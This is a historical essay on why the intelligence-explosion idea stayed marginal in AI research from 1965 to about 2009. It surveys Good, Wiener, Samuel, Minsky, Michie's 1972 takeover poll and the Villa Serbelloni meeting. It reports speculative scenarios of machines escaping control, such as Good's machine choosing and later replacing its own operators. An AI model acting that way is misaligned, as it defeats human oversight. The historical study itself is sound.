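# Why recursive self-improvement stayed marginal in academic AI from the 1960s to the 2000s

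## The idea and what it means to call it marginal

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, including itself, and each improvement makes the next easier to find. The British statistician Irving John Good gave the idea its best-known statement in 1965. He argued that an "ultraintelligent machine", one cleverer than any person, could design even better machines, and that machine intelligence would then rise very rapidly. He called this rise the "intelligence explosion".

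The founders of AI research knew the idea of recursive self-improvement, yet for about forty years it had almost no place in the field's journals, textbooks or research programmes. There are several competing explanations, and how we judge the researchers depends on which is right. The field neglected something important if the argument was sound and urgent, but spent its time sensibly if the argument was empty or nobody could yet do anything with it.

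### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors would be better designers still, so the process would repeat and leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

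Much of this is true by definition, since a machine that beats everyone at all intellectual work also beats every engineer at engineering. The definition does not establish that anyone can build the machine, and it does little to show that the improvement would repeat. A machine may be able to design a better one, but it is unclear how much better, or how long the work would take. The difficulty of finding the next improvement might also grow faster than the designer's ability. Good did not quantify any of this, though later writers did so in growth models of the explosion.

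Good answered two objections. One came from the computer scientist B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good took the remark as proof that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. He granted that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone able to build one could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. The reply matters because it connects human-level AI, a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that an adult can do, to a machine far beyond that. But it is only a guess, and Good did not derive the factor of two.

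The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good answered that such a machine could still gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. The explosion can therefore happen through a series of successor machines or through one machine that keeps rebuilding itself, and the term "recursive self-improvement" covers both.

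### What the 1965 paper is mostly about

Good's paper runs to about fifty pages, including the appendix, and the section on ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up four of them. Some forty pages deal with communication, meaning, recall and the behaviour of groups of neurons. Good modified the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that a thought corresponds to the activity of a large assembly of brain cells. He added smaller "subassemblies" and used them to explain how a brain stores meanings and retrieves memories.

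Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, trained by reward and punishment much as a child is. He thought it would have to handle meanings because storing them takes less memory than storing sentences. If a hundred different sentences can express each proposition, a brain or machine that stored every sentence separately would need 10,000 links between sentences for each link between two propositions. The prospect of an intelligence explosion gave Good a motive for studying memory, which was the subject he wrote about.

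The paper's first sentence also fits poorly with its later reputation as a warning, because Good wanted the machine built soon: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Half in jest, he valued it at a "megakeynes", a million times the value to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, whom someone else had valued at 100,000 million pounds. He added that "the sign is uncertain". The machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make humanity redundant.

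### Turing and von Neumann

Parts of the argument had appeared more than a decade earlier. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline on the web forum Less Wrong, quotes Turing as saying in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Turing added that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. He was thinking of computers that learn from experience, and the quoted passage does not mention machines designing their successors.

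The mathematician John von Neumann came closer to that step in lectures in 1948 and 1949. He asked whether a machine can build anything more complicated than itself. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that the answer is no, yet complex organisms descend from far simpler ones.

Von Neumann resolved the puzzle with a design on paper, described in *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines. A building unit reads a tape and constructs whatever machine the tape describes. A copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and a control unit coordinates the two. If the tape describes the whole apparatus, the machine builds a copy of itself and gives it a copy of the tape. Chance changes to the tape pass to the offspring, some of which can then perform more complex tasks than their parents.

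Von Neumann inferred from this that there is a critical size below which an automaton can build only things simpler than itself. Above that size, construction can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others of greater complexity and higher potential. He guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of parts. lukeprog judges that von Neumann "came very close to articulating the idea of intelligence explosion". That is fair to the general form of the claim, but von Neumann's mechanism is mutation in the instructions, as in biological evolution, whereas Good's gains come from a designer that understands what it is doing, and only Good's version gives a reason to expect the process to be quick.

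### Good's other papers, and his dates

Good first described an explosion in a lecture at IBM on 17 December 1958, which the company printed the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of the lecture is about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Near the end, Good supposed that somebody builds a good enough machine for, say, $100 million and uses it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. Good thought that whether this led to utopia or human extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

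In the same lecture, Good recommended work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, a point that later accounts tend to pass over. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a critical size, so the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He valued the simulation work partly because it would lengthen this transition and give people time to adapt.

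Good returned to the subject in a 1962 essay, *The social implications of artificial intelligence*, and in talks that October and the following January that grew into the 1965 paper. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), his last major treatment of the period, appeared outside the computing literature, in the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. In it he proposed that people concerned about the dangers of the ultraintelligent machine start an association to deal with them. In a passage that lukeprog reproduces, he hoped for a thorough discussion of the implications and safeguards by 1980.

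Good also responded to the suggestion that operators could simply switch the machine off. He said the machine might recommend its own operators, choosing well-paid older men who did not fear for their jobs, and could later replace them with robots. He advised keeping an eye on the machine's "motivation", as people should with politicians.

Good's forecasts moved later over time. In the 1958 lecture he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or from about 1972 to 1988, with 1978 as the central date. He made the guess conditional on success within a century, which he thought odds-on. In 1965 he called it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. By 1970 his date was about 1994, give or take ten years. The central estimate had slipped by about sixteen years in little more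 than a decade, so a reader in 1970 who compared the papers had reason to discount the next date, but not the argument itself, which does not depend on when the first machine arrives.

### Three different ideas

Discussions of this history often treat as one thing what are really a technical aim, a forecast and a warning.

The technical aim is to write programs that improve themselves. Good gave an early definition in the 1958 lecture, where he said that an organisation learns if experience leads it to modify its procedure in a way that tends to improve the procedure. The method of modification is itself a procedure, "of type II", and a system that improves this method is learning at a higher level, with further levels above that. Researchers now call this meta-learning, which improves the learning procedure itself as well as performance on a task. By contrast, an expert system, the kind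 of program that dominated commercial AI in the 1980s, applies hand-written rules taken from specialists to one narrow task, and it usually gets better when people write better rules. Researchers can run a self-improving program to find out whether it works.

The intelligence explosion is a forecast of how far and how fast recursive self-improvement would go once machines did the designing. No experiment of the 1960s or 1970s could have settled whether it was right.

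The warning, or risk argument, is the claim that machines improved in this way could escape human control, so people need to take precautions beforehand. It adds to the forecast a view about what the machines would do and when people should act.

A person can hold any of these three ideas without the others. An engineer can build programs that tune their own learning and expect only modest gains. In 1965, Good accepted the forecast and wanted the machine built early, though he saw the danger. Turing expected machines to take control but did not describe the kind of explosion Good did. The three ideas also fared differently, so silence about the forecast is weak evidence that researchers were silent about the aim. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber maintains that the technical work was never absent.

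### What "marginal" means here

Good complained in 1965 that people made his point "so seldom outside of science fiction". That was the impression of one man with a stake in the idea. Calling an idea marginal is more useful when the word refers to things other people can count.

The most obvious evidence is how many articles in AI journals and proceedings took the intelligence explosion or the risk argument as their subject, and how many researchers cited Good. The reasons for the citations also matter. Good's 1970 paper was briefly famous for disclosing details of his secret wartime work, and a count alone would treat citations of those details as interest in ultraintelligent machines. Textbooks cover what researchers think students must know, so the number of pages they give the idea is also evidence, as is the number of sessions conference organisers give it. Grants and academic posts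 are perhaps the strongest evidence, because they cost money and allow someone to work on a question for years.

An idea is marginal in this sense if it scores close to zero on most of these measures for a long time, relative to the size of the field. A marginal idea can still be known and openly discussed. Participants at a meeting at the Villa Serbelloni in Italy discussed Good's paper, and famous researchers occasionally remarked on superhuman machines throughout the period. A remark in an interview or a popular book shows that the researcher had heard of the idea, but it is not evidence that the field had taken it up as a research topic.

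The period starts in 1965, when Good published the full argument in *Advances in Computers*, where any researcher could find, cite or attack it. An earlier version had been an IBM research report. The period ends in about 2009, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society, convened a panel of researchers on the long-term future of AI, with the intelligence explosion among its topics. Soon afterwards the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, gave the argument a full academic analysis and credited its basic form to Good's 1965 article. After these two events it is no longer accurate to speak of near-silence, though neither made the idea respectable immediately.

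### Four explanations

The explanations on offer for the four decades in between can overlap, though each puts the main cause somewhere else.

One explanation is that the idea came too early, when no existing machine was anywhere near human-level AI. On this view, Good's claim was a premature discovery in the molecular biologist Gunther Stent's sense, meaning that it could not yet be linked by simple logical steps to accepted knowledge.

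Another explanation is that sponsors paid for near-term results and that researchers learned from each AI winter to avoid talking about distant prospects. An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and confidence in it fall after inflated promises.

A sociological explanation is that professional norms kept the subject out through what Thomas Gieryn called boundary-work, the ways scientists separate what counts as science from what does not.

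The remaining explanation is that the argument deserved little attention because its premises were too weak or vague to support the conclusion and gave researchers nothing to test.

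## What the founders of AI said, 1955–1972

Documents from AI's first two decades show that researchers knew of recursive self-improvement, which rules out ignorance of the idea as a simpler explanation than these four. Founders of AI wrote about machines that improve themselves, and two well-known scientists argued in the journal *Science* over whether learning machines could escape control. In 1972 ten men, most of them computer scientists, spent five days beside Lake Como discussing what machine intelligence might do to society.

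### The Dartmouth proposal

AI took its name from a summer study at Dartmouth College in 1956. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) described a two-month, ten-man study of how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems that only people could then solve, "and improve themselves". The four men who signed the proposal were as central to the field as anyone. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky went on to lead AI research at Stanford and MIT, Nathaniel Rochester managed information research at IBM, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had developed the statistical theory of information.

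The 1955 Dartmouth proposal listed "Self-Improvement" as the fifth of its seven topics, in an entry three sentences long. It said that a truly intelligent machine would probably do things "which may best be described as self-improvement", that some schemes for this had already been proposed and deserved more study, and that researchers could probably study the question abstractly as well. The entry did not name the schemes or the people behind them, whereas the entry on neural networks named nine researchers.

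The four men treated self-improvement as one of several technical aims, on a level with abstraction, and wrote nothing about how fast it might go or who would stay in charge. They came near to Good's argument elsewhere in the proposal, where they wrote that the major obstacle to simulating the higher functions of the brain was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have", more than any shortage of computing power. If so, a machine that could write better programs than people would remove the main obstacle to better machines, but they did not draw that conclusion.

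### Wiener's warning

The risk argument reached a large scientific readership five years later, when *Science* published a version of a lecture by Norbert Wiener on 6 May 1960. Wiener, an MIT mathematician who was not part of the Dartmouth group, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He gave the lecture in Chicago in December 1959 to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

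Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that a machine may act too fast for people to correct it. He was disputing a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, so people can always step in and change what it does. He granted that people can probably understand any machine they build, sooner or later. But they may take far longer to understand it than it takes to finish the job, and their criticism would then be ineffective "until long after it is relevant". The argument depends on the machine's speed and does not require it to be more intelligent than people.

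Wiener's main evidence was a program that played checkers. Simple game-playing programs give fixed weights to features such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and choose the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews its past games, works out which weights would have best matched the wins, and uses them in later play. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of learning, such programs could clearly beat the people who had written them. He concluded that the programs escaped "from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

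Wiener arranged machines in levels according to how much of their own policy they could revise. Engineers had built successful machines with a rigid policy and were starting to build machines whose policy improves with learning. Wiener saw "no specific foreseeable limit" to the levels above that. He thought the brain was still superior at the higher levels because it could "modify itself into a new machine", but he expected machines to catch up with people at steadily higher levels. Good had described similar levels in his 1958 lecture, but unlike Good, Wiener did not go on to discuss machines that design their successors.

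Wiener was more precise than Good about what could go wrong. A machine pursues the purpose its builders give it, which may differ from the one they intend. Wiener imagined a learning machine that controls nuclear weapons and trains on war games, because it cannot practice on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may sacrifice national survival to win on points. Similarly, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with bottles that cannot be sold. He compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally, and advised checking that the purpose built into a machine is the one "which we really desire". He also doubted that a machine could be both fully intelligent and fully obedient, and pointed to clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters.

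Wiener therefore had a complete risk argument without an intelligence explosion. A researcher who found Good's forecast fanciful still had Wiener's case to answer.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. His checkers program was the leading example of the machines Wiener had in mind. The extracts from his reply in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* begin, "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic". Samuel wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are those of its programmer, or subsidiary ones it derives from them by rules the programmer has specified. He argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or hold that the human will is an illusion.

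Samuel held to this view over the next few years. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for social scientists, Samuel (1962) described AI as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He explained his reasons more fully to the journalist Gilbert Burck, whose feature in the business magazine *Fortune*, *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), placed him near the centre of opinion among AI researchers.

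Samuel accepted most of the steps in Good's argument. According to Burck, he expected people to write programs that told machines to modify their own rules and the way they modified them. Some programs would enable one machine to write programs for another, and even to design and build "a second and more powerful machine". His one objection was that a machine could do none of this until someone had shown it how. To show it, people would have to understand more than they already did, so they would remain on top.

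The argument's weak point is its assumption that a teacher must always stay ahead of the pupil. Samuel had taught his program to learn from experience, and it became better at checkers than he was. He replied that the program used no technique a person could not know and won through memory, accuracy and speed. That is a fair description of the program, but it gives little reason to think machines would not surpass people at design, since an engineer who never forgot anything and did years of analysis in seconds would be a better engineer even without new methods.

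Samuel allowed one exception, saying that a machine as complex as the brain would act independently of people. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck supported him by estimating that the parts alone would cost over $1 quintillion, but the figures in the article (10 billion cells at 5 cents each, with 100 connections per cell at 1 cent each) add up to only about $10 billion. The exception matters because Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a vast artificial neural network. Samuel and Good thus disagreed more about whether anybody could build such a machine than about what it would do.

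Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, who had written one of the earliest AI programs, rejected Samuel's doctrine. They asked readers to imagine a very large program that many programmers had built independently over a long period. The program would take in a rich stream of information, base each step on what it had found, and modify itself in the light of experience. In a passage that Burck quotes, they argued that its behaviour might at some point surprise even its makers, and that people would then have to call it creative or change the definition of creativity. It would be hard to identify a single programmer whose intentions the machine was carrying out.

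By the early 1970s some researchers considered the question settled. Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, recalled in a survey of AI for *Nature* that Samuel's program had learned to play like a good county player, far better than Samuel himself (*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, 1973). Michie thought this had helped to discredit the cruder versions of the belief that "you only get out what you put in", which made the program evidence against Samuel's own argument.

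However, the program refuted only the cruder claim, that a machine cannot outperform its author. It did not refute Samuel's other claim, that everything the machine does follows from rules somebody wrote. Wiener could accept that claim and keep his warning, since the machines in his examples do exactly what their instructions imply. He located the danger in what Samuel called "subsidiary" intentions. For example, a machine told to maximise output derives the subsidiary aim of making more bottles, and nobody notices in time. In the extracts, Samuel explains where a machine's aims come from but does not show that the programmer can foresee their consequences.

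### Minsky's rapid evolutionary process

Among the Dartmouth proposers, Minsky came closest to stating Good's idea in full, in a passage published in *Scientific American* in September 1966, soon after Good's paper appeared. The magazine reprinted the passage fifty years later as *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*.

Minsky argued that before a program can improve itself substantially, it must have at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and be able to recognise an improvement when it finds one. He saw no inherent reason why a machine should lack either ability. A program with a model of its own workings could treat improving itself as one more problem to solve. The programs of 1966 were "not quite smart enough" for this, since they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once people had written programs with a real capacity for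 self-improvement, Minsky wrote, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin".

Good's intelligence explosion begins with a machine that already surpasses every person. Minsky's process starts earlier, with a program that understands itself well enough to make helpful changes. He also identified what existing programs lacked, which researchers could have worked on. His phrase "not quite" implies that he thought the gap was small, which was far too hopeful.

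The passage contains only a faint warning. Minsky mentioned control in a subordinate clause, "whether or not we could retain some sort of control of the machines", and added "assuming that we would want to". His main point was that the presence of "intellectually superior beings" would utterly change human activities and aspirations. He did not call for precautions, so the word "warning" in the 2016 headline reflects the magazine's interpretation more than what he wrote.

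Minsky and his colleagues also expected very capable machines fairly soon. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, collected several examples. Simon said in 1957 that the range of problems machines could handle would "in a visible future" match the range open to the human mind. Minsky, aged 33, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 he expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" within a generation. (A 1970 article in *Life* magazine attributed a far more dramatic forecast to Minsky, who denied having made it.)

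Muehlhauser also found that later writers often exaggerate the optimism of the period. In 1960, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and jobs that require dealing with others face to face. He was describing how people and machines would divide the work, and he may not have meant human-level AI. The founders still had reason to ask what would come after human-level AI if they expected it within their working lifetimes, and Minsky had published an answer.

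### Michie's poll of 1972

Quotations from famous men may be unrepresentative, because people who make striking predictions get quoted. A poll that Michie reported in *Nature* in February 1973 is a better guide to ordinary opinion. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. One question was how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at the level of an adult human.

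About 27% of the respondents expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later, so roughly three fifths expected it by 2022. Muehlhauser took these percentages from a conference paper that presented the results more readably than Michie's graph.

Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, counted 63 answers to this question in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) and found a median of fifty years. Almost all surveys since have found a shorter median, usually thirty to forty years. Grace concluded that the field had soon given up its very early optimism. Her evidence is better than the usual anecdotes, since the main database of old forecasts held only eleven others from before 1980 when she wrote.

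Grace thought that respondents had only five options, so somebody who expected to wait 35 years may have chosen 50. This coarse scale probably explains why summaries of the poll disagree. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes almost everyone as expecting a wait of more than 20 years, while Muehlhauser counted more than a quarter at 20 years or less. The two most likely differ in how they count the respondents who chose 20 years.

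Another question concerned the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. Michie wrote that about half of those who replied thought the risk "negligible". Most of the others chose "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Most respondents also expected success in machine intelligence to enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy.

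Michie gave no exact figures for the answers, and he did not explain how he had chosen the 67, how many people had declined to take part or how many had skipped the takeover question. Anyone who thought that question silly may have left it blank, which would inflate the share who saw a risk. As Muehlhauser notes, Michie also does not seem to have asked people how confident they were in their dates. None of the questions he reported mentioned machines improving machines, so the answers measure worry about control rather than belief in an intelligence explosion.

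AI Impacts, a forecasting research project, could not tell whether Michie had run the poll himself. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) has since settled the question. Powell found the questionnaire in the Rockefeller Foundation's papers and identified it as one Michie had written for a meeting in Italy and then sent to the larger group.

Even on a sceptical reading, a sizeable minority of the researchers polled in 1972 called machine takeover a substantial risk. Yet Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the timing of human-level AI between then and 2005.

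### The meeting at the Villa Serbelloni

The closest thing to the association Good had proposed in 1970 was a meeting from 11 to 15 June 1972 at the Villa Serbelloni, the Rockefeller Foundation's conference centre on Lake Como. Michie, who had been a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the war and a close friend of Good's there, spent almost two years corresponding with the foundation to arrange the meeting.

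Powell, a historian, reconstructed the meeting from the foundation's files and Michie's papers. The official participants were:

- John McCarthy and Cordell Green from Stanford
- Donald Michie from Edinburgh
- Peter Landin from Queen Mary College, London
- John Alan Robinson from Syracuse University
- Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow from the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto
- Peter Will from IBM
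- Takayasu Ito from Mitsubishi Electric
- Lord Balfour of Burleigh from the Bank of Scotland

Balfour, who had a personal interest in machine intelligence, attended as a "lay assessor". Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, also came. Michie told the foundation that she was a "bona fide member" of the conference, but the villa's director classed her with the other wives as a "non-conferee", and no separate record of her contributions survives. The director also thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

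Two published accounts make mistakes about McCarthy. The historian of AI Margaret Boden wrote in 2016 that he had refused to join the meeting because it was too soon to speculate. Powell shows from the foundation's records that he attended as an expert speaker, but wrongly lists him as a member of MIT. McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, and in April 1972 he wrote to Michie on Stanford letterhead about the line he would take at the meeting. Powell also quotes McCarthy as saying it was "too early to speculate", but cites Boden for the words, so the quotation depends on an account that is wrong about whether he attended.

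Michie included Good's 1965 paper in the reading. He also chose a new article by Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who distrusted the habit of relying on computer experts to protect the public from computers. Two technical papers, one by McCarthy and Patrick Hayes and one by Green, did not discuss social questions. Richard Gregory, a psychologist and former colleague of Michie's at Edinburgh, wrote the paper that had persuaded the foundation to pay, but he did not attend.

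Gregory argued that large social effects often have origins nobody notices. His example was horse-drawn buses, which led builders to put poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, where people fell ill. He also considered a machine acting as a judge, and held that such questions were moral and that measuring outcomes could not settle them. Michie left out Wiener's article in *Science* on machines that people cannot understand in time to control, although the group ended up discussing a similar subject.

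The participants named several dangers. Green's outline of the topics, which Powell quotes, includes a loss of freedom as machines take over decisions from people, and a loss of control "through inability to understand complex systems". Networks that run cities by themselves might disregard human values. Machine intelligence might help "political megalomaniacs", or allow democracies to become tyrannies through better ways of detecting, persuading and coercing people. The group also feared "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence". They could not agree whether merging people with intelligent systems into "mixed societies" would be good or bad.

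Michie described in *Nature* how the loss of control might happen. Computers already helped run industrial plants and look up records. Over time, engineers would use ordinary computing technology to link the networks behind telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic, police, banking and hospitals into total systems. Later these systems would probably acquire planning and decision-making abilities from AI research on robots for space and the oceans. City dwellers could then depend on systems that nobody fully understood or controlled. He listed as remedies procedures for auditing programs, research on programs that can understand other programs, and programs that teach people to use intelligent systems. According to Powell, the group also considered state monitoring and controls on access to large databases.

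None of this involves machines that design better machines. The participants had Good's paper, and Michie asked them about the risk of an ultimate "take-over" in a questionnaire he gave them on the first and last days. But in the dangers that Powell and Michie report, people lose control gradually, because systems grow more complicated and people rely on them more. The meeting is therefore good evidence that leading researchers took the risk argument seriously enough to discuss it for five days, but weak evidence that they were interested in the intelligence explosion.

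In a joint conclusion for the foundation, the group stated that computer science and automation were having "increasingly important social consequences", but that machine intelligence needed more time before it was "developed to any significant degree". They did not recommend any action. Balfour told Michie the same month that he was unsure the time was right for such an exercise. Powell argues that the participants were disingenuous in calling the subject premature, and that one of their motives was fear for their funding.

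### Michie's attempts to continue

Michie told readers of *Nature* that the meeting was an early stage of a study "expected to occupy a number of years". In 1973 he applied for £4,000 to spend two years on the social implications of machine intelligence research. The same group would act as advisers, and extra witnesses would cover the educational, social and political questions that he admitted the meeting had treated superficially. Balfour had advised against the proposal because there "seemed rather little support" among the other participants.

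Michie then tried to reunite the group on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976. Powell found that each attempt failed for lack of money and participants. As his colleagues lost interest, Michie looked outside the field for what he called "broadening influences". He invited the Oxford historian Michael Hurst and the Labour politician Shirley Williams, and separated the planned conference from the regular workshop on machine intelligence to make room for such people. In 1977 he raised the subject again at a workshop in Leningrad, and sometime before 1984 he proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh that included the social aspects of AI.

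Michie had asked for a small sum, and he was an established figure with friends in most of the leading laboratories, but he could not get a second meeting. By the mid-1970s his main correspondent on the subject was Balfour, the banker.

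## Silence inside the field and debate outside it, 1973–2009

While Michie was failing to arrange a second meeting, AI researchers were growing quiet about what might follow human-level AI, and they published very little on it over the next three and a half decades. Outside the field, futurists, science fiction writers and a few scientists kept discussing the idea of an intelligence explosion. By 2008 the idea had attracted so much public interest that the president of the field's main American society thought researchers had to respond.

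### Forecasts, citations and textbooks

Muehlhauser examined 65 published forecasts of human-level AI, only three of which date from between 1971 and 1992. The roboticist Hans Moravec made two and the AI scientist David Waltz made the other. All three extended the growth in computing power to the point where machines might match the human brain. None depended on machines designing better machines, so they are evidence of some interest in human-level AI but not in an intelligence explosion. The gap in known expert surveys was longer, running from Michie's poll to 2005. The boom in expert systems fell within those years, but Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mainly about useful narrow programs.

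The founders still answered journalists who asked for dates. In 1977 McCarthy said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, which he put at "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and guessed that the work would take five to 500 years. By 1981 Minsky was giving a similar range of four to 400 years. These ranges were too wide to plan research around.

Few people read Good's papers for their main subject. In 1970 he proposed an association to study superhuman machines, but the first article to cite his paper from that year for its discussion of them seems to have appeared in 2012. His 1965 paper drew more attention, though mostly outside AI. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of research on catastrophic risks from AI, covers the whole twentieth century in a few paragraphs. It identifies only one other work that shares Good's worry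 that ultraintelligent machines would make people redundant, Lukasiewicz's *The Ignorance Explosion*. One of the rare technical treatments, a growth model by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, was published in a management journal in 1985.

The reference lists of people who wanted to find predecessors are further evidence of the field's silence. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, listed thirty sources in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), including Good's 1965 paper. To support his claim that recognition of the coming upheaval had spread through the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, he cited four works. Three are fiction, including one of his own stories, and the fourth is a piece he wrote for the popular magazine *Omni*. His search was not systematic, and he asked readers for help with one reference. But he cited Minsky and Moravec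 on other points, so he would probably have cited an AI researcher on the runaway itself if he had known of one.

By 2010 there was more to cite. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) cited about two dozen works, but most of those on the intelligence explosion came from edited books, conference talks and unpublished papers. The only one it listed as being in an AI journal was a paper by the economist Robin Hanson on growth driven by machine intelligence, marked as forthcoming. By contrast, Good's paper is the first reference in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), and the third is an article in *Science* with "the next intelligence explosion" in its title.

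The leading textbook raised the question earlier than the journals did. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell traces this to a David Lodge novel he read after moving to Berkeley in the 1980s. In the novel, a young academic asks a panel of famous literary theorists what follows if everyone agrees with them, and none of them has thought about it. Russell realised he could ask the leaders of AI much the same question. They had always wanted to build human-level or superhuman machines but had given "little or no consideration" to what would happen next.

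Russell and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in 1995, with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" It mentioned possible good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. By the third edition, in 2010, many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might be a bad thing, though Russell recalls that they were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". The textbook exposed students to the question from 1995, thirty years after Good's paper, but didn't give them a literature to follow up.

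### How far to trust the counts

People with a stake in the subject produced most of these numbers. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set up to prepare for superhuman AI, assembled the original collection of forecasts. Muehlhauser had run the institute before he reviewed the collection. He warns that people from other circles, such as machine learning, might have found a quite different set. Of the 65 forecasts, 18 come from one close group of futurists and 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The collection would miss a forecast in a technical paper that nobody in the collectors' circles had read, so the figure of three for 1971 to 1992 is a minimum.

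Even before the field went quiet, most AI researchers had published no predictions of when it might reach human-level AI. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications did not mention the question, and the collection includes only five forecasts by the earliest AI scientists from before 1971. The predictions that faded in the 1970s were a handful made by famous men. An explanation of the silence after 1973 therefore has to cover both why the founders dropped the subject and why others did not take it up.

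Researchers who published nothing about the idea did not necessarily disbelieve it. In August 1992 the supercomputer company Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks". Vinge, citing a personal communication, reported that those present generally agreed that minds can exist in things other than brains. He wrote that most also accepted Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. The workshop shows that some professionals discussed the prospect among themselves, although its title was bound to attract believers.

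### Moravec and Vinge

Moravec worked inside the field, as a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, but he published his best-known statement of his views in a book, *Mind Children* (1988), rather than a research paper. Good had guessed when the first ultraintelligent machine would arrive. Moravec estimated the computing power of the brain and calculated when hardware would reach it if the existing trend continued. Other people could check this method and dispute each number. Its weakness is that a computer as powerful as a brain still needs a program, and the hardware trend can't be used to predict when one will exist.

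Vinge combined Moravec's trend with Good's intelligence explosion in a March 1993 talk at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising this for the previous thirty, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

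Vinge called the event "the Singularity", a word that von Neumann had used for a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge argued that greater-than-human intelligence would drive progress much faster, and that this progress would probably include the creation of still more intelligent beings in even less time. He compared the change to the earlier divergence of people from other animals. Animals adapt to new problems at about the speed of natural selection, whereas people can run through possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would be as far ahead of people as people are of other animals.

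Vinge's version of the idea was broader than Good's. He thought that computers might become intelligent, but also that large networks might "wake up", that links with computers might make their users superhuman, or that biologists might improve the human brain. Only some of these routes involve recursive self-improvement. The breadth made his forecast harder to refute, because the other routes would remain open if AI research failed.

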